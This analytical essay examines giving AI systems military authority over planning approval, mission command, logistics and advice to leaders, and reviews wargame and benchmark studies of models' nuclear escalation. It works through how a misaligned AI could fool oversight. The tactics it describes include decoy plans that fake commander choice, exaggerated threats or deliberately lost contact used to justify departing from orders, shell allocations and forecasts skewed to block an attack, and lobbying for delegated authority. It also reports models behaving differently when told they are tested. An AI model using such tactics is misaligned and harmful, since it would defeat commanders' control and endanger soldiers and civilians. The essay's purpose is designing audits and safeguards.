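Kahn and colleagues, drawing on later reporting from 2024, think the account of officers having only seconds to decide was probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement. If so, human control was more real in one respect, because people set the standard. But a commander who lowered the required confidence could add thousands of names at once, and an officer who carefully checked one name would have had no say in that. If an AI set the threshold, it would decide how long the list was, even if officers still checked each name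 carefully.

### When approval is real

Generals have long chosen among plans written by their staff and still held command. A general who knows the ground, has time and can question the staff may have real authority over a plan that others drafted. Ashley Nguyen, an Air Force lieutenant who took part in DASH 3, described some of the AI's plans as "80% solutions" and a foundation to build on. In that case, the AI reduced her work, and she still made the decision.

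AI could even increase a commander's real authority. A general who doubted the three river plans could ask for three more that kept the brigade in the capital and get them within minutes, whereas a human staff might be reluctant to start again. The general would still have to think to ask, and somebody would have to check that the new plans were honest attempts.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) defines meaningful involvement as a sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's output, and recommends decision logs that others can audit. Auditors could use these logs to check whether a headquarters has real authority over its plans.

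| What to record | A sign of real authority | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | People sometimes reject everything the AI offers | A very good AI gives them little to reject |
| Edits | People change the forces, timing or objective | They may only correct the wording |
| Time spent | Harder plans get more time | A plan can sit open on a screen unread |
| Options people added | Commanders sometimes consider and choose them | Staff may add weak options to look diligent |

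None of these is enough alone. Suppose 3% of an AI's plans are unworkable, as with the best tool in DASH 3. A careful reviewer of 100 plans would reject the three bad ones. A careless reviewer who rejected three at random would have the same rejection rate but only a 3% chance of catching any given bad plan. To tell the two apart, an auditor would have to check which plans each reviewer rejected.

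Collecting such records looks feasible. After each trial in the July 2026 DASH, Air Force software showed measurements of how crews had worked with and without the AI tools. The Cove's article suggests that units also record which model recommended a strike, its confidence level and what people did to verify the target. It proposes that a legal officer ask whether the evidence, independently of the AI, supports the target.

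A misaligned AI that knew about the records could try to make it look as if commanders were using their own judgment. It could present the plan it wanted with two obviously worse ones, so that the commander would reject two plans out of three and still choose the one the AI wanted. Auditors should therefore count how often commanders reject the whole set, and how often they then choose a plan that the AI did not write.

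## Giving an AI the latitude of a subordinate commander

After a general approves a plan, other commanders carry it out, and the enemy will probably disrupt parts of it within hours. Western armies deal with this through mission command. The superior states the purpose of an operation and the limits on it, and the subordinate chooses the method. If the orders no longer fit the situation, the subordinate may depart from them to achieve the purpose. An AI in the subordinate's place would therefore have authority to set aside some of its instructions and take actions that nobody had approved in advance.

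### From Prussia to NATO

The German name for this approach is *Auftragstaktik*, or "mission tactics". Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, believed that no plan was reliable after the first encounter with the enemy's main force. According to the U.S. Army's command manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), he wanted orders to state the main objective and leave tactical details to subordinates. The German army wrote his ideas into its regulations in 1888.

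The manual also quotes a letter from Ulysses Grant to William Sherman during the American Civil War. Grant told Sherman to break up an enemy army and damage the enemy's resources, let him decide how, and asked to see his plan. Sherman replied with a plan and restated the aim, so Grant could check that Sherman had understood it.

The US Army now bases mission command on seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders (which state the result to achieve, not the method), disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. NATO's *AJP-01* makes mission command one of the alliance's four basic tenets, and *AJP-3* tells commanders to state their intentions and restrictions, keep some decisions for themselves, and give subordinates the latitude they need. In both US Army and NATO doctrine, a commander who delegates authority remains responsible for how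 subordinates use it.

Armies often fall short of mission command in practice. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend admits that many soldiers find the idea "confusing or insincere". Simonetti and Tripodi contrast a German armoured division that made its own decisions in France in 1940 with an American marine division in Iraq in 2003, whose superiors watched its advance from afar. They fear that automation will move even more decisions to the top. Treating an AI as a subordinate commander would instead pass decisions down to a machine.

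### What each principle presupposes

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) consider which of these principles a machine could meet and compare their ratings with those Robert Bunker published in 2020.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Sometimes | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Sometimes | Yes |
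| Mission orders | Sometimes | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Sometimes | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

The newer ratings are based largely on a fictional story about a driverless vehicle that evacuates a wounded soldier. The story shows how a capable machine might fit the principles, but it is not evidence that any existing machine does.

Mutual trust requires a subordinate whose character colleagues come to know and who has something to lose. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine can't trust its commander in return, but think the commander's confidence in a tested machine could be enough. That seems right if the machine behaves in war as it did in tests, but a scheming AI would not. Commanders also have less leverage over an AI. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, points out that an agent has no career to end, so the human commander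 has to answer for everything it does.

Trust also depends on competence, and an AI's competence can be very uneven. Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task. A commander can usually assume that an officer who has done a hard job can do an easy one, but would have to check an AI on each kind of task separately.

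Shared understanding requires common training and a common professional language. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, think a soldier could state an intent to a swarm of drones if the soldier and the software shared reference points, and they want the Army to collect these as data. The "yes" in the table therefore looks premature. Hepworth and colleagues themselves report that researchers measure shared understanding only in the humans, and that nobody has defined it for the machine.

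Commander's intent assumes a subordinate who can understand a purpose and then adopt it. Understanding it is probably the easier part for a modern language model. The vehicle in the story repeats its mission back to the commander, much as Sherman did to Grant. This tests only comprehension, because a misaligned AI could repeat the purpose perfectly and still not pursue it.

Disciplined initiative depends on subordinates who can tell when orders no longer fit the situation, and who depart from them only to serve the commander's purpose. The U.S. Army makes such departures a duty when subordinates can't reach their commander or would miss an opportunity by waiting for an answer.

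Both papers answer "yes" on risk acceptance because machines are good at calculating risks. But calculating a risk is different from deciding whether it is worth taking. In the story, the vehicle estimates the travel time and the chance of detection for three routes, and the commander decides how much delay for the wounded soldier is acceptable to protect the rest of the unit. If the vehicle made that decision, it would have to judge how much each life counts.

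### "Hold the crossing until the evacuation ends"

Suppose people are fleeing a town across the only bridge for miles, with enemy troops approaching behind them. The commander wants the townspeople to reach safety. An AI controls the drones, armed robots and barriers at the bridge, and the commander orders it to "hold the crossing until the evacuation ends". The AI could do exactly that in at least three ways that defeat the purpose:

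- It closes the bridge to everyone, because enemy soldiers might be hiding in the crowd. The bridge stays in friendly hands and the townspeople stay on the wrong side of it.
- It turns back the remaining buses, declares the evacuation over and withdraws. It has held the crossing until the evacuation ended, but only because it ended the evacuation.
- It leaves as soon as the last bus is across. Enemy troops drive over the undamaged bridge and catch the buses on the road.

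A human captain would probably reject all three, because captains know why armies evacuate towns. The commander could state the purpose by adding "so that the townspeople reach safety". This would correct an AI that had misunderstood the order, but not one that understood it and cared more about something else, such as preserving its drones.

The commander could also close the gaps one at a time. The order might require the AI to keep the bridge open to civilians, wait for the mayor to confirm that everyone has left, and stay for another hour. Each addition rules out a bad reading but leaves the AI less freedom to respond to surprises. If the enemy finds a ford upstream, an AI ordered to stay for the extra hour will have to keep guarding a bridge the enemy no longer needs.

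The US Army's manual advises that a statement of intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, expects the intent given to a future AI to be far longer. His *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) imagines one of tens of thousands of pages, which would be the only order that people gave the AI during the war. Staff would have to write in every moral limit, since the AI would otherwise pursue the intent ruthlessly. At a page a minute, one officer would need about eight working weeks to read 20,000 pages, without stopping to consider how one page affected another. It is hard to see how a commander could know what such an order allowed.

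### When discretion pays

In economic models of delegation, a superior benefits from giving a subordinate discretion when the subordinate knows more and wants nearly the same thing. The US Army likewise argues that nobody is well enough informed to make every important decision, and that subordinates often understand the fighting around them better than their superiors do. Armies can largely take shared aims for granted because they select, train, promote and punish their officers.

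Suppose the only question is when to leave the crossing. Headquarters has to set a time in advance, and the best time will be either three hours earlier or three hours later than that, with equal probability. Let the harm be the square of the error in hours, so that large errors count much more than small ones. The set time is always three hours off, so the harm is 9.

A subordinate at the bridge can see the best time to leave. Headquarters should delegate the decision if the subordinate always stays one hour too long, a harm of 1, but set a fixed time if the subordinate always stays four hours too long, a harm of 16. The two options do equal harm at three hours. A fixed time does more harm when headquarters knows less, so the less headquarters knows, the more it should tolerate a difference in aims.

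With an AI, the commander may not know how large the difference is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the AI wants exactly what headquarters wants and a 10% chance that it wants to stay ten hours too long. The table gives the average harm if the AI obeys whatever limit it has.

| | Fixed time | Any time the AI chooses | AI chooses within three hours of headquarters' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares headquarters' aims | 9 | 0 | 0 |
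| AI wants to stay ten hours too long | 9 | 100 | 18 |
| 90% chance of the first, 10% of the second | 9 | 10 | 1.8 |

Giving the AI complete freedom is slightly worse than fixing when it leaves, even though the AI is probably aligned. Limited freedom is much better than either, but only because headquarters knows the range that contains the right time. A real order also involves many choices. A limit on when the AI leaves would not stop it from closing the bridge, so someone would have to test whether the written limits covered the ways the mission could go wrong.

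The model also leaves out deception. An AI at the bridge might know which of its claims headquarters could check. Its better information would normally be the reason to give it discretion, but that information would also help a misaligned AI find a believable excuse.

### Initiative that looks like disobedience

Suppose the AI leaves the bridge two hours early and reports that enemy troops are crossing at the ford. If the report is true, the AI may have saved the townspeople, and its commander should be pleased. If the AI exaggerated the threat to protect its drones, it has abandoned the townspeople. Headquarters gets the same message and sees the same movement in both cases, so it needs its own evidence about the ford to know which one happened.

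Hepworth and colleagues' story contains a similar problem. The commander tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour, and the commander approves when told. The paper presents the vehicle's decision as what a good human subordinate would have done.

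The decision seems sensible because the wounded soldier needs surgery and the delay is small. But in the story, the commander knows about the tree and the failed message only from the vehicle. A misaligned vehicle could have sent the same report to justify going the other way.

A rule that widens an AI's authority when it loses contact also gives a misaligned AI a reason to lose contact, for example by driving into a valley with no signal. Engineers could have separate equipment record whether the link had really failed. They could also reduce the AI's authority when it loses contact, but then the vehicle might have waited by the tree while the soldier's condition got worse.

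Under existing American doctrine, subordinates report what they intend to do when they can, then do it unless their commander forbids it. A British note in NATO's AJP-01 says that challenge, as well as initiative, is essential to mission command. An AI that had to raise objections or announce its intentions before acting would give people a chance to examine its reasons, as long as the communications link worked and there was time.

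The US government seems to want autonomous weapons to be obedient. Nichols reports that a June 2026 national security memorandum ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to ensure that the weapons "respect the chain of command". Under mission command, a subordinate may have to depart from an order to respect the chain of command, so the new directive would need to specify whether a machine may ever do so.

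### Intent or detailed orders?

Those who want to command AI by intent argue that detailed orders are too slow and too easy to disrupt. Hepworth and colleagues note that constant human control needs a reliable radio link, which an enemy can jam. Lacey goes much further, predicting that once AI matches people at every mental task, an army that pauses for human intervention will be destroyed. Lacey would still have people decide whether to start a war.

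The argument from speed is strong for choices that must be made within seconds, such as which drone should intercept a missile. It is weaker for a decision such as whether to abandon a bridge, when a commander may have several minutes to reply. It therefore supports letting an AI choose some methods more than it supports letting it run a campaign.

Nichols is more cautious than Lacey. He commands dozens of AI agents in his basement as a hobby, and admits that this experience doesn't translate to war. He proposes year-long trials in which about six officers each lead a unit of AI agents with ten human members. The trials would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and stop short of lethal force.

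*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* also favours keeping mission command, but with ways for people to intervene, conditions for aborting a mission, and a clear division between human and machine authority. It quotes the American strategist John Boyd, who described mission command as a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior grants wide freedom over how to achieve it. A commander who can't tell whether an AI will serve their intent has much less reason to grant it that freedom.

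The case for confining AI to detailed orders can also draw on the US Army's manual, which tells commanders to consider trust, shared understanding, and legal and ethical ambiguity when they decide how tightly to control subordinates. It lists river crossings among the operations that may need more centralised control, because many units have to act together. By these standards, an AI whose aims nobody can verify should have little latitude in such an operation.

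Detailed orders have drawbacks even when the AI is aligned. In the example above, the fixed time is always three hours wrong. Somebody also has to write the orders and rewrite them as the battle changes. If human staff are too slow, an army will be tempted to give the work to another AI, like the planning tools the US Air Force has tested. The machines at the bridge would then have almost no discretion, but the AI that wrote their orders could have a great deal, and it might also be writing orders for every other bridge on the river.

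## Authority over supply and transport

A brigade can carry out an order to cross a river only if it has fuel for its vehicles, shells for its guns and trucks to bring more of both. Sustainment is the military term for the supply, transport, maintenance, medical care and personnel support that keep forces fighting. An AI that managed sustainment could stop the brigade even if it had no authority over the brigade's orders.

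A unit short of ammunition may hold its ground but can't attack, and one short of fuel can't move. Without spare parts, tanks and aircraft stay in the workshop. Lift, the capacity to carry people and cargo, limits how fast anything arrives, and the aircraft that deliver shells may also have to evacuate the wounded. National Defense University's *Research Topics* mentions projections of more than 1,000 casualties a day in a war over Taiwan. If 1,000 wounded soldiers needed evacuation every day and the aircraft had room for 900, field hospitals would have 1,000 extra patients after ten days, and a commander might have to stop attacking.

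### How a shortage of trucks chose the attacker in 1944

In the introduction to *Supplying War*, a 1977 history of logistics, Martin van Creveld argues that supplies, transport and roads limit what a commander can do before strategy becomes relevant. The book's cases include the Allied campaign in north-western Europe in 1944.

After breaking out of Normandy that summer, the Allies covered in 19 days the ground that planners had expected to take 260, according to Ruppenthal's *Logistics and the Broad-Front Strategy*. Railways and pipelines couldn't keep up, so trucks had to carry most of the supplies. In early September, the US First Army was getting about 3,300 tons a day and General Patton's Third Army 2,500, roughly half of what they needed.

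By late September, the supply organisation could support an attack by one American army, and only if all the other American forces went on the defensive. The Ruhr was a more important objective than the Saar, which lay in front of Patton's Third Army, so Third Army got the smaller share of supplies. According to *Forward Movements*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, from 27 September First Army got 5,400 tons a day for ten divisions, or 540 tons per division, and Third Army got 3,100 tons for eight, or about 390 per division. The army group's supply chief thought a division needed 650 tons a day to fight effectively. Earlier that month, the Americans had immobilised three divisions to use their trucks for hauling supplies.

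In 1944, generals chose which forces would attack, and that choice determined how supplies were divided. If an AI divided the supplies, its allocation could determine which forces were able to attack.

### What the current tools may do

Indo-Pacific Command, which runs US operations in the Pacific, is one of the organisations behind the Joint Sustainment Decision Tool. The Pentagon wants the tool to forecast weeks ahead what forces will need and to generate options for supplying them. Jamison (2026) reports in *ASI, Watchtower Labs Secure DIU AI Logistics Prototype Contracts* that the project began in August 2025 and that two companies are building prototypes.

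Logisticians are testing the prototypes until at least March 2027. One of the testers, Lieutenant Colonel James Toomey of Northern Command, describes the tool in Federal News Network's *DoD building AI tools to predict, mitigate risks to sustainment supply chain* (2026). It searches deployment plans with thousands of rows for conflicts, alerts planners to shortfalls and recommends solutions within seconds. Toomey says people with a spreadsheet would need days or weeks. As he describes it, the tool forecasts and recommends but issues no orders. Stanley describes a larger role, calling it an "AI-native decision layer" that expands the command's ability to "structure command and control".

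Toomey also expects the tool to reduce bias, because people who have worked hard on a plan want it to win. An AI may have no pride in a plan, but it could still have biases from its training, and a misaligned AI would have its own reasons to favor a particular plan. Toomey wants senior leaders who aren't logisticians to be able to use the tool after a few minutes of clicking around, but they would probably be the least able to tell when a recommendation was wrong.

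The Marines are testing a similar product, Manifest, for their forces across the Pacific. Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026) reports that Manifest combines repair records, stocks and suppliers' delivery times, and compares courses of action by readiness, cost and risk. Its maker, Tagup, says Manifest cut purchasing costs in Marine medical logistics by 25% without harming readiness.

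These tools depend on data about what is moving where. During the Iran war, according to Stanley, the Pentagon set up two-way data sharing with GATES, which tracks air cargo and passengers, and TRAC2ES, which tracks patients during medical evacuation. Stanley doesn't specify whether an AI may change the records in either system. That permission would matter as much here as on a command network, because an aircraft that the records show as full gets no more cargo.

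Predictive maintenance software uses sensor readings and repair histories to estimate when a part is likely to fail, so that mechanics can replace it before it does. The US Army is developing an AI maintenance tool to relieve soldiers of "cognitive and administrative burden", according to Nicholaus Saacks in Federal News Network's *This AI tool could transform Army maintenance* (2026). If soldiers do less of the diagnosis themselves, fewer will be able to tell whether a part the software flags for replacement is really worn out.

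Other projects come closer to giving orders. The Defense Innovation Unit (2025) reported that the Pentagon still scheduled its logistical movements by hand, and that it was working with Amazon, Google and C3 AI to automate flight schedules. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the whole US military, plans software that will flag late purchase orders and contact the suppliers automatically. The US Army's *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics* suggests AI could reroute shipments when ports are damaged and help decide which supplies go first.

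| System | Forecasts | Recommends | Issues orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Sustainment Decision Tool | Needs and shortfalls | Ways to supply a force | No |
| Manifest | Demand and delivery times | What to store where | No |
| GATES and TRAC2ES data | No | No | No, but other software can use the records |
| Predictive maintenance | Failures | Repairs and parts | Not usually |
| Planned purchasing software | No | Flags late orders | Contacts suppliers by itself |
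| Proposed rerouting of shipments | Damage to ports | New routes and priorities | It might |

An AI that only forecasts could still rule out a plan. In one scenario from Richard and colleagues, a planning agent sends the supply question to a second agent and combines its answer with others into courses of action. If the second agent reports that nobody can supply a river crossing, the commander may never see the plan. In another scenario, an agent reads logistics data from across the force and proposes moving units without being asked.

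### Dividing 6,000 shells

Suppose three brigades share 6,000 artillery shells a day. Each needs 1,500 to defend its position and 3,000 to attack. If every brigade must at least be able to defend itself, only one can attack, because two attacks and one defence would take 7,500 shells. Whoever divides the shells therefore decides which brigade attacks.

| North | Centre | South | What the brigades can do |
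|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 | North attacks, the others hold |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 3,000 | South attacks, the others hold |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | All hold, nobody attacks |
| 2,900 | 1,550 | 1,550 | All hold, nobody attacks |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 | North and centre attack, south can't defend itself |

If the commander has ordered the northern brigade to attack, an AI could prevent the attack by giving every brigade the same number of shells, which looks like the fairest division in the table. On paper, leaving the northern brigade 100 shells short, less than 2% of the day's supply, would also prevent it. But real brigades don't have such exact thresholds, and one with 2,900 shells would probably attack anyway with slightly less fire. The equal division is more reliable because it leaves the brigade a third short of what the attack needs.

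An AI without the authority to divide the shells could get the same result with a forecast. If it predicted that only 5,400 shells would arrive tomorrow, the commander would probably postpone an attack in the north, because the attack would appear to leave 2,400 for two brigades that need 3,000 between them. If 6,000 arrived after all, the extra 600 would expose the mistake. But if the staff had booked trucks for only 5,400, only 5,400 would arrive and the forecast would look accurate.

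Supply forecasts can be wrong by much more than 10%. In November 1944, the main American army group and its aircraft received 12,400 tons a day, against a target of 20,000 set by Eisenhower's headquarters.

### Why a shortage may draw less attention than a strike

Allocating shells among units doesn't kill anybody directly, so a supply tool falls outside the usual definitions of autonomous weapons. An agent could leave a brigade without fuel, and the Pentagon's assurance that Agent Network doesn't autonomously select or strike targets would still be true. Targets also go through legal review, whereas the rules for deliveries concern priorities, stock levels and forms, which a busy commander may be glad to leave to software.

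Shortages also have many innocent causes. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time American F-35 fighters could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% in 2021 to 44% in 2025. Long-standing problems included a lack of spare parts. The US has more than 800 of these aircraft, so somebody who misdirected enough parts to ground eight more would lower the figure by about one percentage point, when it was already falling by almost six points a year.

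Even historians can mistake a deliberate shortage for bad luck. Allied forces sank several Axis oil tankers at crucial moments of the North African campaign in 1942, and van Creveld called the sinkings "fortuitous". Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on van Creveld’s “Supplying War”* (2021) points out that the secret of Allied codebreaking had become widely known only two years before van Creveld's book came out. Axis commanders knew somebody was sinking their ships, but not how much the enemy knew about the sailings.

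A supplier can also meet a tonnage target with the wrong goods. In 1944, the organisation that ran the American supply lines often filled spare truck space with whatever was within reach, and the armies suspected it of caring more about tonnage records than about what they needed. An AI could deliver a brigade's full tonnage every day and still leave out an item its guns can't fire without.

### Records, hoards and borrowed trucks

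Scarcity can make supply one of the most closely watched subjects in a war. In September 1944, General Bradley personally approved the division of tonnage between his armies. Ruppenthal writes that the decision to advance on a broad front, which rested largely on logistics, has caused perhaps as much argument as any the supreme commander made in western Europe. A misaligned AI that openly starved one army of supplies would therefore face angry generals within days. It would run much less risk by making smaller differences in allocation while supplies seemed adequate.

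Moving thousands of tons of supplies takes days or weeks, which gives people time to notice if the trucks are going to the wrong place. The delay also makes the mistake harder to undo, because the trucks have to come back.

Every delivery should leave a record, but records can conflict. The supply organisation claimed to have delivered 127,000 tons over nine days in September 1944, while the armies reported receiving 84,000. Much of the dispute concerned 40,000 tons that the armies had left behind as they advanced, and that the supply organisation had already taken credit for once. Modern tracking should prevent some of this confusion, as long as the AI that divides the supplies doesn't also keep the records.

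Many people handle each shipment. Even if drivers see only their own loads, a quartermaster who knows that the depot is full will ask why the brigade has no supplies.

Hoarding and improvisation are probably the strongest protection. The American armies had used their own trucks to fetch 23,000 of the 84,000 tons they reported, so more than a quarter didn't depend on the supply organisation's transport. Unreliable deliveries also encouraged them to ask for more than they needed and to hoard what they got. In the shell example, a brigade that receives 2,000 shells a day and fires 1,500 saves 3,000 in six days. Together with its daily ration, those shells would let it attack for three days without the AI's approval.

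Armies have also won with far less than they had planned for. In *War of the accountants*, another chapter of *Supplying War*, van Creveld notes that Napoleon got fewer than half the wagons he wanted for his 1805 campaign, which was one of his most successful. An AI that withheld supplies might not stop a determined commander.

New software could weaken these protections by making hoards visible and smaller. The Defense Logistics Agency wants to know what stocks its customers hold so that it can optimise inventory across the whole department. It reports that this method has cut inventories by as much as 35% in some businesses, and that a cut of that size in its own inventory would be worth almost $6 billion. But units with smaller reserves would depend more on the next delivery and on whoever decided where it went.

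### Stopping a brigade and commanding one

An AI with authority over supply could delay an attack, favour one commander over another, or immobilise a brigade by withholding its fuel. It couldn't send the brigade anywhere or make its soldiers shoot, because the brigade would still take orders from its own officers.

Withholding supplies also prevents movement better than it disarms people. The northern brigade can no longer attack once it loses a third of its 3,000 shells, but it can defend itself until it has lost more than half. Soldiers already stationed in the capital need hardly any fuel or artillery to protect parliament. An AI would therefore find it much easier to keep a loyal brigade from returning to the capital than to overcome one already there.

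Withholding fuel and transport could still decide a coup, since plotters with a few battalions can win if all other units stay put. An AI that also directed armed drones would be more dangerous, because it could supply its own force and immobilise the others. With no plotters and no force of its own, the AI could stop the army from moving, but the government would still be in office and many officers would be trying to find out why they had no fuel.

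## AI advisers to political and military leaders

Leaders might rely on an AI adviser when they decide what tasks and permissions every other system gets, even though the adviser commands nobody. For example, if an AI with authority over supply withheld fuel from a brigade, the government could take that authority away, but an AI adviser could influence whether the government did so.

Suppose a prime minister consults an AI during the war over the occupied province. The table shows how slanted answers to five questions could change what happens lower in the chain of command.

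| The leader's decision | A slanted answer | What it could change lower down |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to fight | The invader will give way once the alliance attacks | Every headquarters starts planning an offensive |
| War aims | The province is worth little without both banks of the river | The army needs the crossings, and perhaps the loyal brigade to take them |
| Escalation | Striking depots inside the invader's borders carries little risk | Staff can put a new set of targets on their lists |
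| Terms of peace | The invader is close to collapse, so a ceasefire can wait | The war goes on, along with any emergency powers |
| Delegation | Waiting for human approval is costing lives at the river | Planning software gets permission to move units itself |

The last decision, a delegation of authority, may be the most useful to a misaligned AI because it stays in force until somebody withdraws it. The AI might have to win the arguments for the other decisions again whenever the situation changed. It could also recommend giving the authority to copies of itself, much as the AI in the scenario *AI 2027* proposes that officials give it an experimental army.

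In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) describe two ways AI could contribute to a decision to go to war. Machines could start a war themselves, for example through a clash between underwater drones or an automated response to a cyberattack. Or software could give predictions and recommendations to people who still make the decision. Erskine and Miller argue that researchers have concentrated on weapons and targeting and neglected the earlier question of whether to fight.

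Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will mistake fluent text for careful judgement and hand over responsibility for the decision, though they don't expect AI to escape human control. They argue that language models predict text and cannot seek truth or deliberate. That is a weak guide to the quality of the advice, because a system built to predict text may still forecast events well. But the danger they describe doesn't depend on this argument, because a leader who defers too readily is exposed to a misaligned adviser as well as an incompetent one.

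Promises to keep people in charge don't address the influence of AI advisers. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a president who launched a strike on an AI's advice would be keeping that promise.

### What leaders have asked chatbots

There is little public evidence of leaders consulting AI about war. The best-known case concerns President Trump and Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. InternetUA's *Трамп може радитись з ШІ щодо важливих політичних рішень* (2026), which relays reporting by Time and Politico, describes a White House meeting with Musk in December 2025. Trump reportedly spent several hours asking Grok about his presidency, his legacy and how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that Maduro was an unpopular dictator and that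 Venezuelans might welcome his capture. Trump ordered the operation to capture Maduro a few weeks later.

The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) notes that there is no evidence that the chatbot determined the operation. Trump may already have made up his mind, or his intelligence agencies may have told him the same thing. However, the reported question was factual, and a reassuring answer can make an operation look easier without changing what the leader wants.

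Two senior Democrats in Congress, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House in October 2026 to preserve its official exchanges with chatbots and brief them by 11 November. The White House replied that it keeps all required records. Even with every prompt and answer, investigators could not judge how much the chatbots' advice mattered without also knowing what human advisers had said.

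AI output can also reach a leader who never uses AI. Greenbaum (2026) writes in *How An AI Chatbot Seemingly 'Almost Started A War'* that false information from a chatbot reportedly ended up in a US intelligence report. A president who read such a report would have no reason to treat it as advice from an AI.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers began testing language models in simulated crises before the current models existed. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, summarised in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, five models made military and foreign-policy decisions for simulated nations. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a US-China wargame.

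Kenneth Payne of King's College London has since run longer games with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

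| Model | Went at least as far as using tactical nuclear weapons | Went at least as far as threatening a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages are based on only 14 appearances by each model, counting both sides when it played itself, so 7% is a single game. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice through simulated accidents, which replaced a player's move with a more extreme one.

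GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it look much more cautious. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

No model chose any of the eight available concessions in any game, even when it was losing. An adviser that behaved the same way would give poor advice on peace terms. But every game ended with a winner, so the models may have had little reason to concede.

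*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by international-relations experts. The models recommended actions for a state and did not play against an opponent. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

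In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of responses. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model recommended actual use in less than 2% of responses. The average rate was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because some states rely more on nuclear threats than others. An earlier CSIS benchmark on foreign-policy decisions also found that recommendations differed between models and between the countries they advised.

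Models that showed restraint in a crisis did not always show it on other subjects. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it declined to cooperate with arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven. A government that tested an adviser only on crises would learn little about its advice on treaties.

The models also often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. This gives influence to whoever asks the questions. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an aide who asks five times has about a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once, and could then show the president only that answer.

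### What a simulated game can and cannot show

Simulated games are useful for testing how small changes affect a model's advice, because the experimenter can hold everything else constant. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed nation facing an opponent that could not retaliate, and ran each combination of model, language and scenario 30 times. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a strike in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Five other models launched strikes in at least 68% of runs in every language and scenario.

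These figures are a poor guide to how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real president. Touchent presented the decision as a board game, told the models that their leaders expected to win, and made launching the best move. Several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch. Jensen and colleagues' questions are more realistic, but their benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether a human adviser would threaten nuclear force more or less often than the models.

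Models may also behave differently when they are told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, collected 12,800 judgements from 20 models about whether to start a war. Half of the prompts began with a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. That sentence cut the average willingness to start the war from about 21 to 7 on a 100-point scale, and the score fell for every model.

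The extra sentence also changed which factor most affected the models' answers. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12 when it was included. A scheming AI could change its answers this way on purpose, but Chupilkin points out that the result doesn't establish deception, since the models may have adjusted to what the question seemed to require.

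These experiments have a more basic limit as evidence about misalignment, because they measure how aggressive a model is, not whether it has a hidden aim. A misaligned adviser might want war, peace or a long stalemate, depending on its goal. It could give moderate advice in every crisis and still push for more authority whenever the subject came up. The games also include no human leaders, so they can't show whether a leader would follow the advice.

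### Could an AI talk a leader into something?

Persuasion experiments with people show that AI can change opinions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, an AI or a human persuader tried to change someone's view on a British policy question. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had time to prepare and could win cash bonuses. On a 100-point scale, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

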